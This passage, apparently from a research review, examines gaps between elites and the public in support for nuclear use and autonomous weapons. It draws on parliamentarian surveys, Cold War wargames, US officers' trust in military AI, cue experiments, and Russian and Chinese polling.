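Members of parliament were half as likely as citizens to accept nuclear use, but the sample included only 101 members, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 percentage points. The gap in outright opposition is wider and more certain. Members were 19 points more likely to oppose nuclear use, partly because only 16% of them had no opinion, compared with 28% of citizens. Among people who took a side, about 8% of members and 19% of citizens accepted nuclear use.

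The members were more likely than citizens to believe that the bombs deter a nuclear attack and to want them to stay in Germany, so they weren't more hostile to nuclear weapons in general. Onderco and Smetana suggest that politicians hear more diplomatic talk about how unacceptable nuclear use would be, and know more about its consequences. The survey didn't test either explanation.

It also didn't put German soldiers' lives at stake, so it can't show whether the members' restraint would survive a choice like the one in the Iran scenario. In a companion article on German citizens and parliamentarians, *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2022) found gaps on nuclear use, deterrence, withdrawal and the feasibility of global disarmament. In Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf also found substantial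 gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*.

For *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran the same experiment in the United States with the public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and with a group of military officers and strategists after it began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Citizens who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or considered them an important issue, answered more like the elites. Logan therefore attributes the gap to how little most people know and think about the subject. Some other trait of well-informed citizens, such as their education, might also explain their caution.

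### What senior officials did in wargames

Survey respondents spend a few minutes, usually alone, considering an imagined war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used a richer source, the records of 26 American wargames from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials and officers played out a crisis, sometimes against an enemy without nuclear weapons, and then explained their decisions in recorded discussions. Some players also faced real nuclear crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked on how realistic the games had been.

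The elite players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one game, they couldn't see how nuclear bombing would prevent further attacks, even though the designers had made small battlefield weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could. According to *Article Review 120*, Ludvik's (2019) assessment of Pauly's study, they were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Both groups had time to discuss their choices, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

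Pauly counted the games in which players gave each of five kinds of reason for holding back:

| Reason | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Fear of setting a precedent, the public's main objection in the Al Qaeda experiment, came up in only one game. Ludvik concludes that if a nuclear taboo existed, most policymakers hardly shared it. That may go too far, because officials trained to argue about strategy may not voice their moral objections in front of colleagues, or may express them as worries about the country's reputation. But the records contain no sign that a taboo was the main reason for restraint.

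Ludvik also questions how much it proves that players in some games did not use nuclear weapons. The appendix describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected a nuclear strike. He considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. The players also knew that their decisions would not kill anyone.

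If Pauly's count is roughly right, elite restraint was mostly conditional. Officials who hold back because they fear retaliation have less reason to do so against an enemy that can't retaliate, as in most of the survey scenarios where the public supports a strike. The wargames are therefore good evidence that Cold War officials were cautious, but weaker evidence that their successors would refuse to use a nuclear weapon when it seemed safe and useful.

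### Different levels, similar responses

Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis seems to contradict these gaps. It combined 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people, and compared the effects of 162 treatments on the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects on elites and the public differed significantly in 39 cases. Chance alone would produce about eight such differences, and after a correction for this, 19 remained. Kertzer found no significant difference in the other 88% of cases.

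Both findings can be true because a paired survey measures levels of support, while Kertzer compared how much support changes. For example, researchers might ask officials and citizens whether they would approve of a nuclear strike, and tell half of each group that it would save 5,000 soldiers.

| | Officials | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| No soldiers mentioned | 10% | 40% |
| The strike would save 5,000 soldiers | 25% | 55% |
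| Effect of mentioning the soldiers | +15 points | +15 points |

The information about soldiers shifts officials and citizens by the same amount, so Kertzer's method would find no difference between them. But that shift creates a majority for the strike among citizens and still leaves three-quarters of officials unwilling to approve it. If real elites behave like this, experiments on the public can show which arguments would move a cabinet, but not how close the cabinet is to agreeing.

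Kertzer also compared how American leaders and citizens answered 1,504 matched foreign policy questions in polls between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests that elites' opinions differ from the public's largely because their backgrounds differ, not because holding power changes how people think.

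Elites and citizens can still disagree when their answers are highly correlated. If leaders' support were 20 points below citizens' on every question, the correlation would be 1. Whether education and age fully explain elite caution matters for theories of elite behavior, but the people in charge would be just as cautious either way, because cabinets and general staffs consist mainly of educated, older people.

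Guntermann and Lenz confirmed most of Kertzer's results but found a weakness in the comparison of elite and public responses. Few of the treatments had clearly affected either group, and when a treatment affects neither, their responses match for that reason alone. After excluding 23 results that didn't come from genuine political treatments and combining similar ones, they found significant differences in 21 of 90 cases. Only 30 treatments had a clear effect on elites, and in 19 of those (63%), the effect on the public was significantly different.

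The 63% probably overstates the difference. In small samples, some effects look large by chance, and selecting only the treatments that clearly affected elites favors those effects. Guntermann and Lenz caution that 30 treatments are too few for strong conclusions. Still, Kertzer's 88% gives too much confidence that public experiments can predict how leaders will react.

A recent study on a subject closer to weapons restraint supports Kertzer. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments on arms exports that Tobias Risse and Christoph Steinert ran with citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. Human rights violations and benefits to the exporting country both influenced support, and the researchers found no evidence that citizens and politicians weighed them differently.

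Elites aren't always more cautious than the public. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez surveyed 253 staff members of the US executive branch and about 1,000 citizens in the winter of 2022–23. Among those who received no extra information, 68% of the staff wanted tougher sanctions on Russia, compared with 55% of the public. The gap shrank when he compared the staff with similar citizens. Sanctions are very different from nuclear strikes, but the result is a reason not to assume that the German and American findings extend to every coercive policy.

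### What officers want from military AI

Military officers have particular influence over AI because they test it, field it and decide how far to rely on it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the senior officers from whom the country draws its generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55.

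The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. Each officer rated nine versions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how some of the features changed average trust.

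| Change in the technology or its use | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

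Officers disliked full autonomy, especially for strikes. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote. But they also trusted a manually operated system less than one that shared control with a person. Maximum precision raised their trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. Their opposition to autonomy therefore looks largely conditional, like that of the Americans who accepted an autonomous drone when it made fewer mistakes. Across all the versions, even fully autonomous technology scored 0.59, a little above the neutral point.

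Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers. They trusted technology less when it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. One officer reported accepting civilian deaths only if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. This is only one person's comment, but it is a far stricter rule than the thousand civilian deaths per soldier saved that a fifth of Slovic's respondents accepted.

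Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology did not significantly affect the officers' trust in it, although news of rivals' programs makes the public more supportive of building autonomous weapons. The two results are compatible because an officer can want to match a Chinese weapon without trusting the technology. One respondent thought that if China had the technology, it might also have found ways to counter it.

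Lushenko presents his results as evidence on AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but they are better evidence on AI used on the battlefield. Officers read about a technology on a ground, air or space platform that carried out missions such as strikes, and many of them probably pictured a drone rather than software that advises a general. Lushenko proposes that later surveys refer explicitly to decisions about deterrence or ending a war.

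The experiment also can't show that officers are more restrained than the public, because no civilians took part. There is little other evidence. In Carpenter's survey, veterans were somewhat more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents. Some ground controllers distrusted even drones flown by human pilots, but neither group makes national policy.

The closest study to a paired survey of legislators and the public on autonomous weapons is about nuclear threats. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. In some versions of the scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons through an automated system that could launch them without further human intervention. All three samples provided some evidence, though not consistent evidence, that automation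 made the threat more believable or made Britain more likely to back down.

Respondents judged how well Russia's threat would work, not whether automating a launch was right. But the result points to a reason a government might automate a launch decision even if its own officials consider that too dangerous. A leader who has automated the launch can no longer easily back down, and an opponent who knows this may give way first.

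### Who answers an elite survey?

Elite samples are usually small. If researchers divide 100 politicians equally between two versions of a story, the 95% interval for a difference in support can be as wide as plus or minus 20 points. A study of that size would often miss an effect large enough to decide a vote. Comparisons between subgroups are even less precise. Only 92 of the German parliamentarians disclosed their party, an average of about 15 for each of the six party groups in the Bundestag.

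Most busy people also decline to take part. YouGov invited every member of the Bundestag and then telephoned those who hadn't replied until it had about 100 responses, so roughly six in seven members did not take part. The sample resembled the whole parliament in party, gender and region, but it might still contain too many members who feel strongly about nuclear weapons. An assistant might also answer in the politician's place. Guntermann and Lenz checked for this by looking separately at studies that interviewed elites in person, and the results hardly changed.

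Researchers often settle for people who are easier to reach than senior leaders. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy about serving alongside autonomous weapons, but cadets are decades away from senior command. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) compared 750 members of the general public with 750 American service members and veterans. Such a sample can show whether military experience changes people's views, but few of its members would ever advise a president, and the veterans no longer have to carry out orders.

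In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, an early survey for the US Army Research Office, Moshkina and Arkin tried to compare policymakers, the military, robotics researchers and the public. They analyzed only the robotics researchers' answers quantitatively, so their comparison can't show how large any gap between the groups is.

Elites may also guard their answers more than citizens do. A politician who approves of a nuclear strike in a survey risks a scandal if the answer leaks, and an officer knows that the laws of war require the military to protect civilians, so both have reason to sound more restrained than they are. Lushenko removed identifying details from his data, and conjoint experiments reduce the pressure somewhat because nine features vary at once and no single one stands out as the feature being tested. Onderco and Smetana asked directly about nuclear use, so guarded answers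 could explain part of the gap they found.

Even a perfect sample of politicians would leave out most of what matters about the leader who makes the final decision. The German cabinet and its American counterparts, not the Bundestag, would decide whether to use the nuclear bombs at Büchel. Onderco and Smetana think German ministers would probably resemble other members of parliament, since most are career politicians. This is plausible for a cabinet, whose members can restrain each other. It is less reassuring where one person can give the order, because a president may be far less cautious than the average official. Another concern is that some officials change their own views when they learn what the public wants, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports.

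## How far can leaders and events change opinion in wartime?

In most experiments on weapons restraint, respondents read about a war and answer immediately, without hearing politicians debate it. In a real war, a government that abandoned a restraint would defend its decision, political opponents might criticize it, and news from the front would keep arriving. Political scientists disagree about which of these influences matters most, and therefore about how much freedom a leader has.

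### Rallies, cues and events

John Mueller, who devised the formula linking casualties to support for a war, also described the rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for a leader after a sudden and dramatic international event that directly involves the country. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some respondents in the Iran scenario approved of a nuclear strike they would not have chosen, simply because the president had ordered it. A rally would probably add to their number, even though it raises support for the leader rather than for a particular weapon.

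Other scholars give more weight to elite cues, the signals from politicians, parties or experts that people use to form opinions. John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people know little about foreign policy. Those who follow the news hear more of what politicians say, and they accept it mainly from the side they already trust. Gelpi and Assaf's *The Trump Taboo Test* explains that Gabriel Lenz goes further, arguing that voters often adopt a candidate's positions because they already like the candidate, rather than choosing a candidate who shares their positions.

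Adam Berinsky applied this idea to wars. He found that ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the Second World War while their leaders disagreed, and moved together once Pearl Harbor had united the leaders. During the Iraq War, he told some people how many Americans had died. Many had the number wrong, but learning the correct one hardly changed their support for the war. Berinsky also argued that people can take cues from a leader they oppose, and that many Democrats turned against the Iraq War because Bush supported it, even though their own party's leaders were divided.

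Christopher Gelpi and others reply that the public responds to events more than to partisan rhetoric. Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff add that learning what their peers think can change people's opinions without any guidance from politicians. The table shows what to expect under each account if a government announced that it would start using a weapon it had renounced.

| Account | If the other party agrees | If the other party objects |
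|---|---|---|
| Rally effect | Support rises quickly in both parties, then fades | A smaller rise, mostly among the government's own supporters |
| Elite cues | Support rises in both parties, most among people who follow politics | The parties' supporters move apart |
| Events | Support depends on the danger, and on whether the weapon works and what it costs | Much the same |
| Social peers | Support rises if people hear that others like them approve | People follow their own circle, even against their party |

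The effects of leaders and events are hard to separate in practice. Richard Brody argued that rallies happen largely because opposition politicians stay quiet in the first days of a crisis, which would make a rally a response to elite cues. But opposition politicians are also most likely to stay quiet when an event is so shocking that the public would have reacted anyway.

The wartime polls on poison gas are some evidence that events can change opinion. American opposition to using gas fell as losses in the Pacific mounted, although the Army never ran its planned campaign to change people's minds. But some newspapers called for using gas, so the public had some cues besides the events themselves.

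### Trump's statements about nuclear weapons

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump suggested that Japan and other allies might acquire nuclear weapons and said he would consider using such weapons against the Islamic State (ISIS). Earlier researchers had to invent statements like these because no mainstream American politician was making them. Gelpi and Assaf used Trump's actual statements in an experiment the week before the election with 1,567 American adults, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

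Each respondent read one of three news stories based on actual reports. In the stories, a Republican politician criticized President Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, supported nuclear weapons for allies, or entertained a nuclear strike on ISIS. Half of the respondents read that the politician was Trump, and the other half that he was Paul Evans, a fictional Senate candidate. Criticizing the Iran deal was a normal Republican position, so that story tested the effect of an ordinary partisan cue. The other two stories broke with views that both parties had held for decades.

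Trump was no more persuasive than the fictional Evans on any of the three subjects, so Gelpi and Assaf combined the results for the two speakers. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for people who read a different story and the second is for people who had just read the relevant statement. The different story was about nuclear weapons for allies in the first row and about the Iran deal in the other rows.

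| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Iran deal makes the world less safe | 40% → 40% | 46% → 58% | 63% → 78% |
| Oppose the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons | 14% → 16% | 20% → 18% | 29% → 24% |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is "very important" | 73% → 72% | 69% → 58% | 77% → 57% |
| The US should be willing to use nuclear weapons first | 18% → 19% | 28% → 24% | 40% → 32% |
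| Favor using tactical nuclear weapons against ISIS | 23% → 22% | 24% → 24% | 44% → 43% |

The first row matches what Zaller would expect. Republicans followed a Republican politician, Democrats ignored him, and independents were in between. But when the same politician called for something outside the old consensus, his own party's voters did not follow. Gelpi and Assaf conclude that people who support the norm against using nuclear weapons first have internalized it firmly enough to resist their own party.

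That conclusion is stronger for the general question about first use than for the question about ISIS. Each party had only about 175 people per story, so the change among Republicans on ISIS could be anywhere from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 9. On the general question, the data all but rule out a rise of more than two or three points.

The comparison group may also have hidden some of the effect, because everyone in the experiment read something. People in that group had just read about the dangers of a nuclear Iran, which could have made them more willing to strike first. It could also have made the spread of nuclear weapons seem more urgent, so part of the 20-point fall in the third row may come from the Iran story raising the first figure rather than from Trump's argument lowering the second.

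Many respondents must also have heard Trump's views long before the survey. If his campaign had already persuaded the Republicans who could be persuaded, the experiment would find no further change. The Iran deal result weakens this objection, because politicians had been arguing about the deal for more than a year and one more news story still moved Republicans by 15 points.

If the fall in the third row is mostly real, it matters more than its place in the study suggests. Republicans didn't abandon the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but fewer of them thought stopping the spread of these weapons was very important. A leader who wants to drop a restraint may not need voters to agree, as long as they don't care enough to punish the decision.

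The experiment is evidence that one politician couldn't easily increase support for using nuclear weapons against ISIS, but that support was already fairly high. About 31% of the whole sample, and more than two-fifths of Republicans, favored using them whichever story they had read.

### Reminders of the record and of the moral case

Cues can also encourage restraint. According to Allison and colleagues, Abigail Post and Todd Sechser argued in 2017 that information about the long record of not using nuclear weapons and about the weapons' immorality can temper strategic thinking. This fits the effect of Carpenter and Montgomery's moral question in the Iran scenario.

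Such reminders may have helped the norm survive Trump's statements. Just before answering the question about ISIS, everyone heard that some Americans considered first use immoral and likely to encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, while others saw it as a way to end the conflict quickly and save lives. The general question about first use contained no such reply to Trump, but support didn't rise there either.

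Opponents of a nuclear strike could use both arguments in a real debate. Once a country had used a nuclear weapon, however, they could no longer appeal to an unbroken record of non-use, while the other argument would be as strong as before.

### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

In the summer of 2023, President Biden authorized sending Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and are banned by many countries. This was a real case of a leader setting aside a restraint, although Ukraine's army would fire the weapons and no American soldiers were in danger.

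Americans were mostly against it. In a poll of 2,056 adults that July, reported in Quinnipiac University's *Nearly Half of Voters Would Consider a Third-Party Presidential Candidate in 2024*, 51% disapproved and 39% approved. YouGov (2023) found 42% opposed and 33% in favor at almost the same time. Allison and colleagues cite a poll in which a plurality of Democrats backed the transfer, while a majority of Republicans opposed it. Quinnipiac found a narrow majority among Democrats:

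| Quinnipiac poll, July 2023 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of sending cluster munitions | 52% | 37% | 30% |
| Disapprove | 36% | 53% | 64% |
| Say supporting Ukraine is in the national interest | 83% | 63% | 47% |
| Approve of Biden's handling of foreign policy | 76% | 32% | 8% |

The parties reversed their usual positions in the Quinnipiac poll. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to choose a nuclear strike in the Iran scenario, but in this poll they were the ones who objected to a weapon that endangers civilians. An obvious explanation is that both sides were reacting to Biden, whom the question named.

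But people who wanted to help Ukraine may have been readier to send it anything useful, which would also explain the figures. The parties differed by 22 points on cluster munitions but by 36 points on whether supporting Ukraine was in the national interest. YouGov also found Democrats more favorable than Republicans to every kind of aid it asked about. People's views on Ukraine may have come partly from party leaders, but that would be a cue about the war rather than about the weapon.

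Loyalty to Biden had clear limits. Democrats' approval of the transfer was 24 points lower than their approval of his foreign policy as a whole. Among Republicans, 30% supported the transfer although only 8% approved of his foreign policy. Quinnipiac also told all respondents that human rights groups thought the weapons endangered civilians, which probably lowered approval in both parties. Neither poll measured opinion before the announcement, so they can't show whether Biden persuaded anyone.

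### Treaties that few people know about

Cues should be more powerful when people know little about the subject. In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue that arms control is so technical that people judge each treaty by simple rules of thumb, and that politicians and experts can change their minds by appealing to those rules. The researchers tested the theory with a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, followed by an experiment on elite cues in the United States and Britain, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*.

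An earlier survey supports their starting point. In autumn 2023, 5,002 people in the same five countries reported rather limited knowledge of nuclear arms control, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024).

In another experiment, Herzog, Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons showed 1,219 Americans criticisms of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Official criticism increased opposition to the treaty, especially when it gave substantive reasons about security or the treaty's institutions. Cues from people's social groups also moved opinion, as Kertzer and Zeitzoff would expect, but direct exposure to the official arguments was the most effective. None of the cues had much effect on respondents' existing opposition to the weapons themselves.

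Governments can therefore turn people against a ban without making them like the weapon. That may be enough for a government that wants to remain free to use the weapon, because a country that never joins a treaty faces one less obstacle when a war starts.

### Europeans before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023), in *Hawks in the making?*, surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the second survey, respondents viewed nuclear deterrence more favorably and were more willing to use nuclear weapons, and far fewer wanted American nuclear bombs withdrawn from Europe. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the shift.

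*How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* (Horovitz and Onderco, 2023) reports that the share of Germans who thought the American weapons in their country contributed to deterrence rose from just under 40% in 2020 to around 60% in 2022. In 2022, more than half wanted the weapons to stay, up from 10% in 2016, and 12% wanted them modernized and increased in number.

Some of that second rise probably comes from differences between the survey questions. In surveys between 2015 and 2021, the share of Germans who wanted to end the arrangement varied from 57% to 85%, yet in 2019 only a third said that Germany should "abandon nuclear protection". Onderco and Smetana's paired survey in 2020 found that 41% favored unconditional withdrawal, and a 2022 survey found that 30% wanted the weapons withdrawn. If the questions in the 2020 and 2022 surveys are comparable, opinion moved by about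 11 points, much less than the comparison with 2016 implies.

Germans had become more comfortable with the ally-controlled nuclear weapons already in their country, but more than 70% opposed acquiring their own in summer 2022, and 90% did in October.

The panel study can't separate the invasion's effect on German opinion from the effect of what politicians and experts were saying, because that changed at the same time and everyone in the panel lived through both. Horovitz and Onderco report that few people in politics had been willing to defend nuclear deterrence in public before 2022. Afterwards, experts who stressed deterrence displaced those who had favored negotiation, and the government bought F-35 fighters that can carry the American bombs.

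By 2023, German attitudes had begun to move back, and Horovitz and Onderco expected this to continue as the war received less attention. This partial return within about a year resembles a rally more than a lasting change of values. Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons stayed stable, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, so the war did not make people everywhere more hawkish.

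### When cues work and when they fail

Guisinger and Saunders found in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2016) that the source of a message matters much more on some international issues than on others. On some issues, even an expert from the opposing side can shift opinion, while on others only party messages have any effect. The evidence on weapons suggests a similar division. Official arguments moved people on the nuclear ban treaty, which most had probably thought little about, and a party cue moved Republicans on the Iran deal, which was already a partisan issue. Cues had little or no effect when they challenged people's existing objections to the weapon itself.

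A government could probably change public opinion about autonomous weapons, like opinion about treaties, more easily than opinion about the atomic bomb. Horowitz suspected that many people make up their answers about autonomous weapons on the spot, and opinions formed that way should be easier to change.

Even the evidence that people resist nuclear cues comes from a narrow test. Trump was a candidate speaking against the consensus, with no authority to order a strike, and the country had suffered no recent shock like Pearl Harbor. If a president had just lost thousands of soldiers and had the other party's support, a rally in public support, united leaders and a frightening event would all push opinion toward the president's position. No experiment has combined these three conditions. Leaders also respond to public opinion, as Smetana, Sukin and colleagues found in *Atomic Responsiveness*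 (2025), so a president who expected a hostile reaction might never give the cue.

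## Do people in Russia, China and other non-democracies think differently?

Most experiments so far have taken place in democracies, where people can criticize a war without risking prison. Researchers know much less about opinion in authoritarian states, although these states are more belligerent on average, especially when one person dominates them, according to *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin’s propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion*.

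### Would Russians use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat?

*From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud*, by Smetana and Onderco, describes a 2021 experiment on a representative sample of Russians. Respondents read about a war with NATO in the Baltic states in which Moscow considered a limited use of nuclear weapons, either a demonstration explosion or a strike on a NATO base, to shock NATO into backing down.

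A large majority preferred to risk losing the war, and 28% would have agreed with the strike. Some respondents read that NATO missiles had hit Russian territory, but they were not significantly more or less likely to approve.

Smetana and Onderco repeated the study in June 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine (*What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2024). Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organization, surveyed 1,600 adults in 50 regions. This time 29% agreed with a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland to prevent defeat in the Baltics, and 28% agreed with a strike on a military target in Ukraine to avoid losing Crimea. More people, 36%, agreed with a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea.

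The war and two years of nuclear threats on television had therefore hardly changed Russian opinion, while many Europeans had become more willing to use nuclear weapons. Smetana and Onderco also argue that fear of retaliation alone doesn't explain the result for Ukraine, since no nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend it. I put less weight on this argument than they do, because Western governments had threatened to respond forcefully to any nuclear use, and Russians could easily have expected them to do so.

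*Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, a later analysis of the same data from Peace Research Center Prague, suggests that total approval may have stayed stable because two changes offset each other. The idea of using nuclear weapons became more normal in Russia, while fear of NATO's reaction grew. If so, moral objection has weakened, and approval could rise if Russians stopped expecting retaliation.

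Russians seem to have been more willing than Germans to accept nuclear use. In Onderco and Smetana's paired survey, which also concerned a war in the Baltics, only 19% of German citizens with an opinion accepted it. Americans are a less fair comparison. About 59% of them would have approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, a higher share than among Russians, but Iran could not have answered with nuclear weapons.

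### Levada's polls on Ukraine

Ordinary polls on nuclear use in Ukraine have given very different results. The table combines figures from Smeltz's *Most Russians Oppose Using Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* with Levada polls reported in the Levada Center's *On the Possibility of Using Nuclear Weapons in the Ukrainian Conflict* (2023) and *Conflict with Ukraine* (2025), the Kyiv Independent's *More and more Russians think a nuclear strike on Ukraine is justified* (2024), and Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026).

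| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Is using a tactical nuclear weapon justified? | 3%, plus 23% only if the other side uses one first | 69% |
| April 2023 | Could nuclear use be justified? | 29% | 56% |
| May 2023 | Must Russia use nuclear weapons to win, or never use them? | 10% | 86% |
| June 2024 | Could nuclear use be justified? | 34% | 52% |
| June 2025 | Same | 24% | 65% |
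| June 2026 | Same | 29% | 60% |

Support fell by 19 points between April and May 2023, almost certainly because the question changed. Someone who thinks nuclear use "could" be justified may be imagining a reply to a nuclear attack, whereas the May question tied nuclear use to winning. The 2022 poll supports this reading, since nearly everyone who accepted nuclear use did so only if the other side used nuclear weapons first.

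Opinion can change even when the wording stays the same. The share who thought nuclear use could be justified peaked at 39% in November 2024, the month Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, then fell by 15 points in seven months. In The Moscow Times' *More Russians Favor Peace Talks With Ukraine Than Ever but It's Complicated* (2025), Levada's director, Denis Volkov, blamed constant discussion by officials and the media for making nuclear use seem possible. The later fall suggests this effect can wear off. Smetana and Onderco finished their repeat study before the peak, so they can't tell whether approval of a specific strike also rose.

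*Putin's Nuclear Threats Scare Russians Too* (Shulga, 2024) describes a March 2023 survey in which 88% of respondents opposed a nuclear strike on Ukraine but only 65% opposed strikes on NATO countries. If respondents had feared only retaliation, more of them should have opposed strikes on NATO countries than on Ukraine.

### What Chinese respondents say about nuclear weapons and Taiwan

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and many scholars believe that its culture favors moderation in war. Naomi Egel and Lincoln Hines surveyed about 1,000 Chinese people online and found that they considered nuclear weapons important for national security but strongly opposed using them. An online sample leaves out many older and rural people. Stanford FSI's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems* disputes the idea that China adheres to the taboo against using nuclear weapons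 more closely than any other country.

Researchers have asked more often about taking Taiwan by force. These surveys concern whether to start a war rather than how to fight it, so they are only indirect evidence on weapons restraint. Their results also vary widely. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) reports that 6% favored armed unification in a ten-city survey in 2013, compared with 85.1% in an online survey in 2016. Opinion could not plausibly have changed that much in three years.

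*Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (Liu and Li, 2023) reports a better survey. Of its 1,824 respondents, 55% supported a full-scale war to take Taiwan and a third opposed it, according to Wong's *Just over half mainland Chinese people back full-scale war*. But war was no more popular than milder options, including small-scale fighting, coercing Taiwan into talks and keeping the status quo. Only 1% rejected every option except full-scale war. A poll that asked only about full-scale war would have made the public look far more committed to it.

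The newest figures come from a survey that ended in January. China Pulse's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) found that 38% thought force should not be used for unification under any circumstances, while 47% disagreed. Taipei Times (2026) reports that 51% rejected force in a pilot survey the previous summer. If Taiwan declared independence, 81% would support limited attacks on its outlying islands, but only 32% would support a full-scale attack.

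At least 19% of respondents must therefore have both ruled out unification by force and supported attacking the islands (38 + 81 − 100 = 19). They may see stopping independence as different from forcing unification. Or, like the Americans who called attacks on civilians wrong and then chose such an attack, they may hold a principle but set it aside in a specific case.

Evidence from other non-democracies is thin. The Belfer Center's *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* describes a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. Respondents endorsed the nuclear taboo but still approved of nuclear strikes in some scenarios, so this inconsistency isn't limited to Americans.

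### Fear, refusals and state media

Russians and Chinese may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Partly to allow for self-censorship, Raymond Kuo of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, thought true Chinese support for using force against Taiwan might be as low as 25%, according to Taipei Times (2023). That was his judgment rather than a measurement.

The safe answer isn't always obvious. Chinese law allows the government to use force against Taiwan under certain conditions, so the 51% who rejected force under any circumstances contradicted official policy. In Russia, television pundits call for nuclear strikes while the Kremlin is usually more careful, so a nervous respondent could reasonably give either answer. Fear probably distorts answers about supporting the army much more than answers about nuclear use.

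Refusals can also bias a poll, even when everyone who answers tells the truth. Suppose half of a population supports a war, and pollsters get answers from 40% of supporters but only 20% of opponents. If they approach 1,000 people, 200 supporters and 100 opponents will take part, and the poll will show 67% support.

Polling method seems to have little effect on reported support for the war. The Atlantic Council's *The reluctant consensus* (2024) reports that support stayed around 70–75% in both face-to-face and telephone polls, and that online polls gave similar results. If people were mainly afraid of the interviewer, support should have been lower online. But people who fear that the state is watching may trust a website no more than they trust an interviewer.

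State media pose a different problem because they can change what people sincerely think. In the experiment on Putin's propaganda, run on 4,144 Russians before the invasion, his arguments increased support for military action. Such effects may be hard to undo. In late 2022, researchers showed fact-checks of pro-invasion claims to people in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and two other countries. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports that the corrections did not change people's views of the war.

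### How a list experiment finds a hidden opinion

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two equal groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a car". The other group sees the same three plus "I support the war". Everyone says how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones.

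If the control group averages 1.60 and the other group averages 2.15, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.55. An estimated 55% of people therefore support the war. If 70% say so when asked directly, about 15% are pretending. (These figures are invented.)

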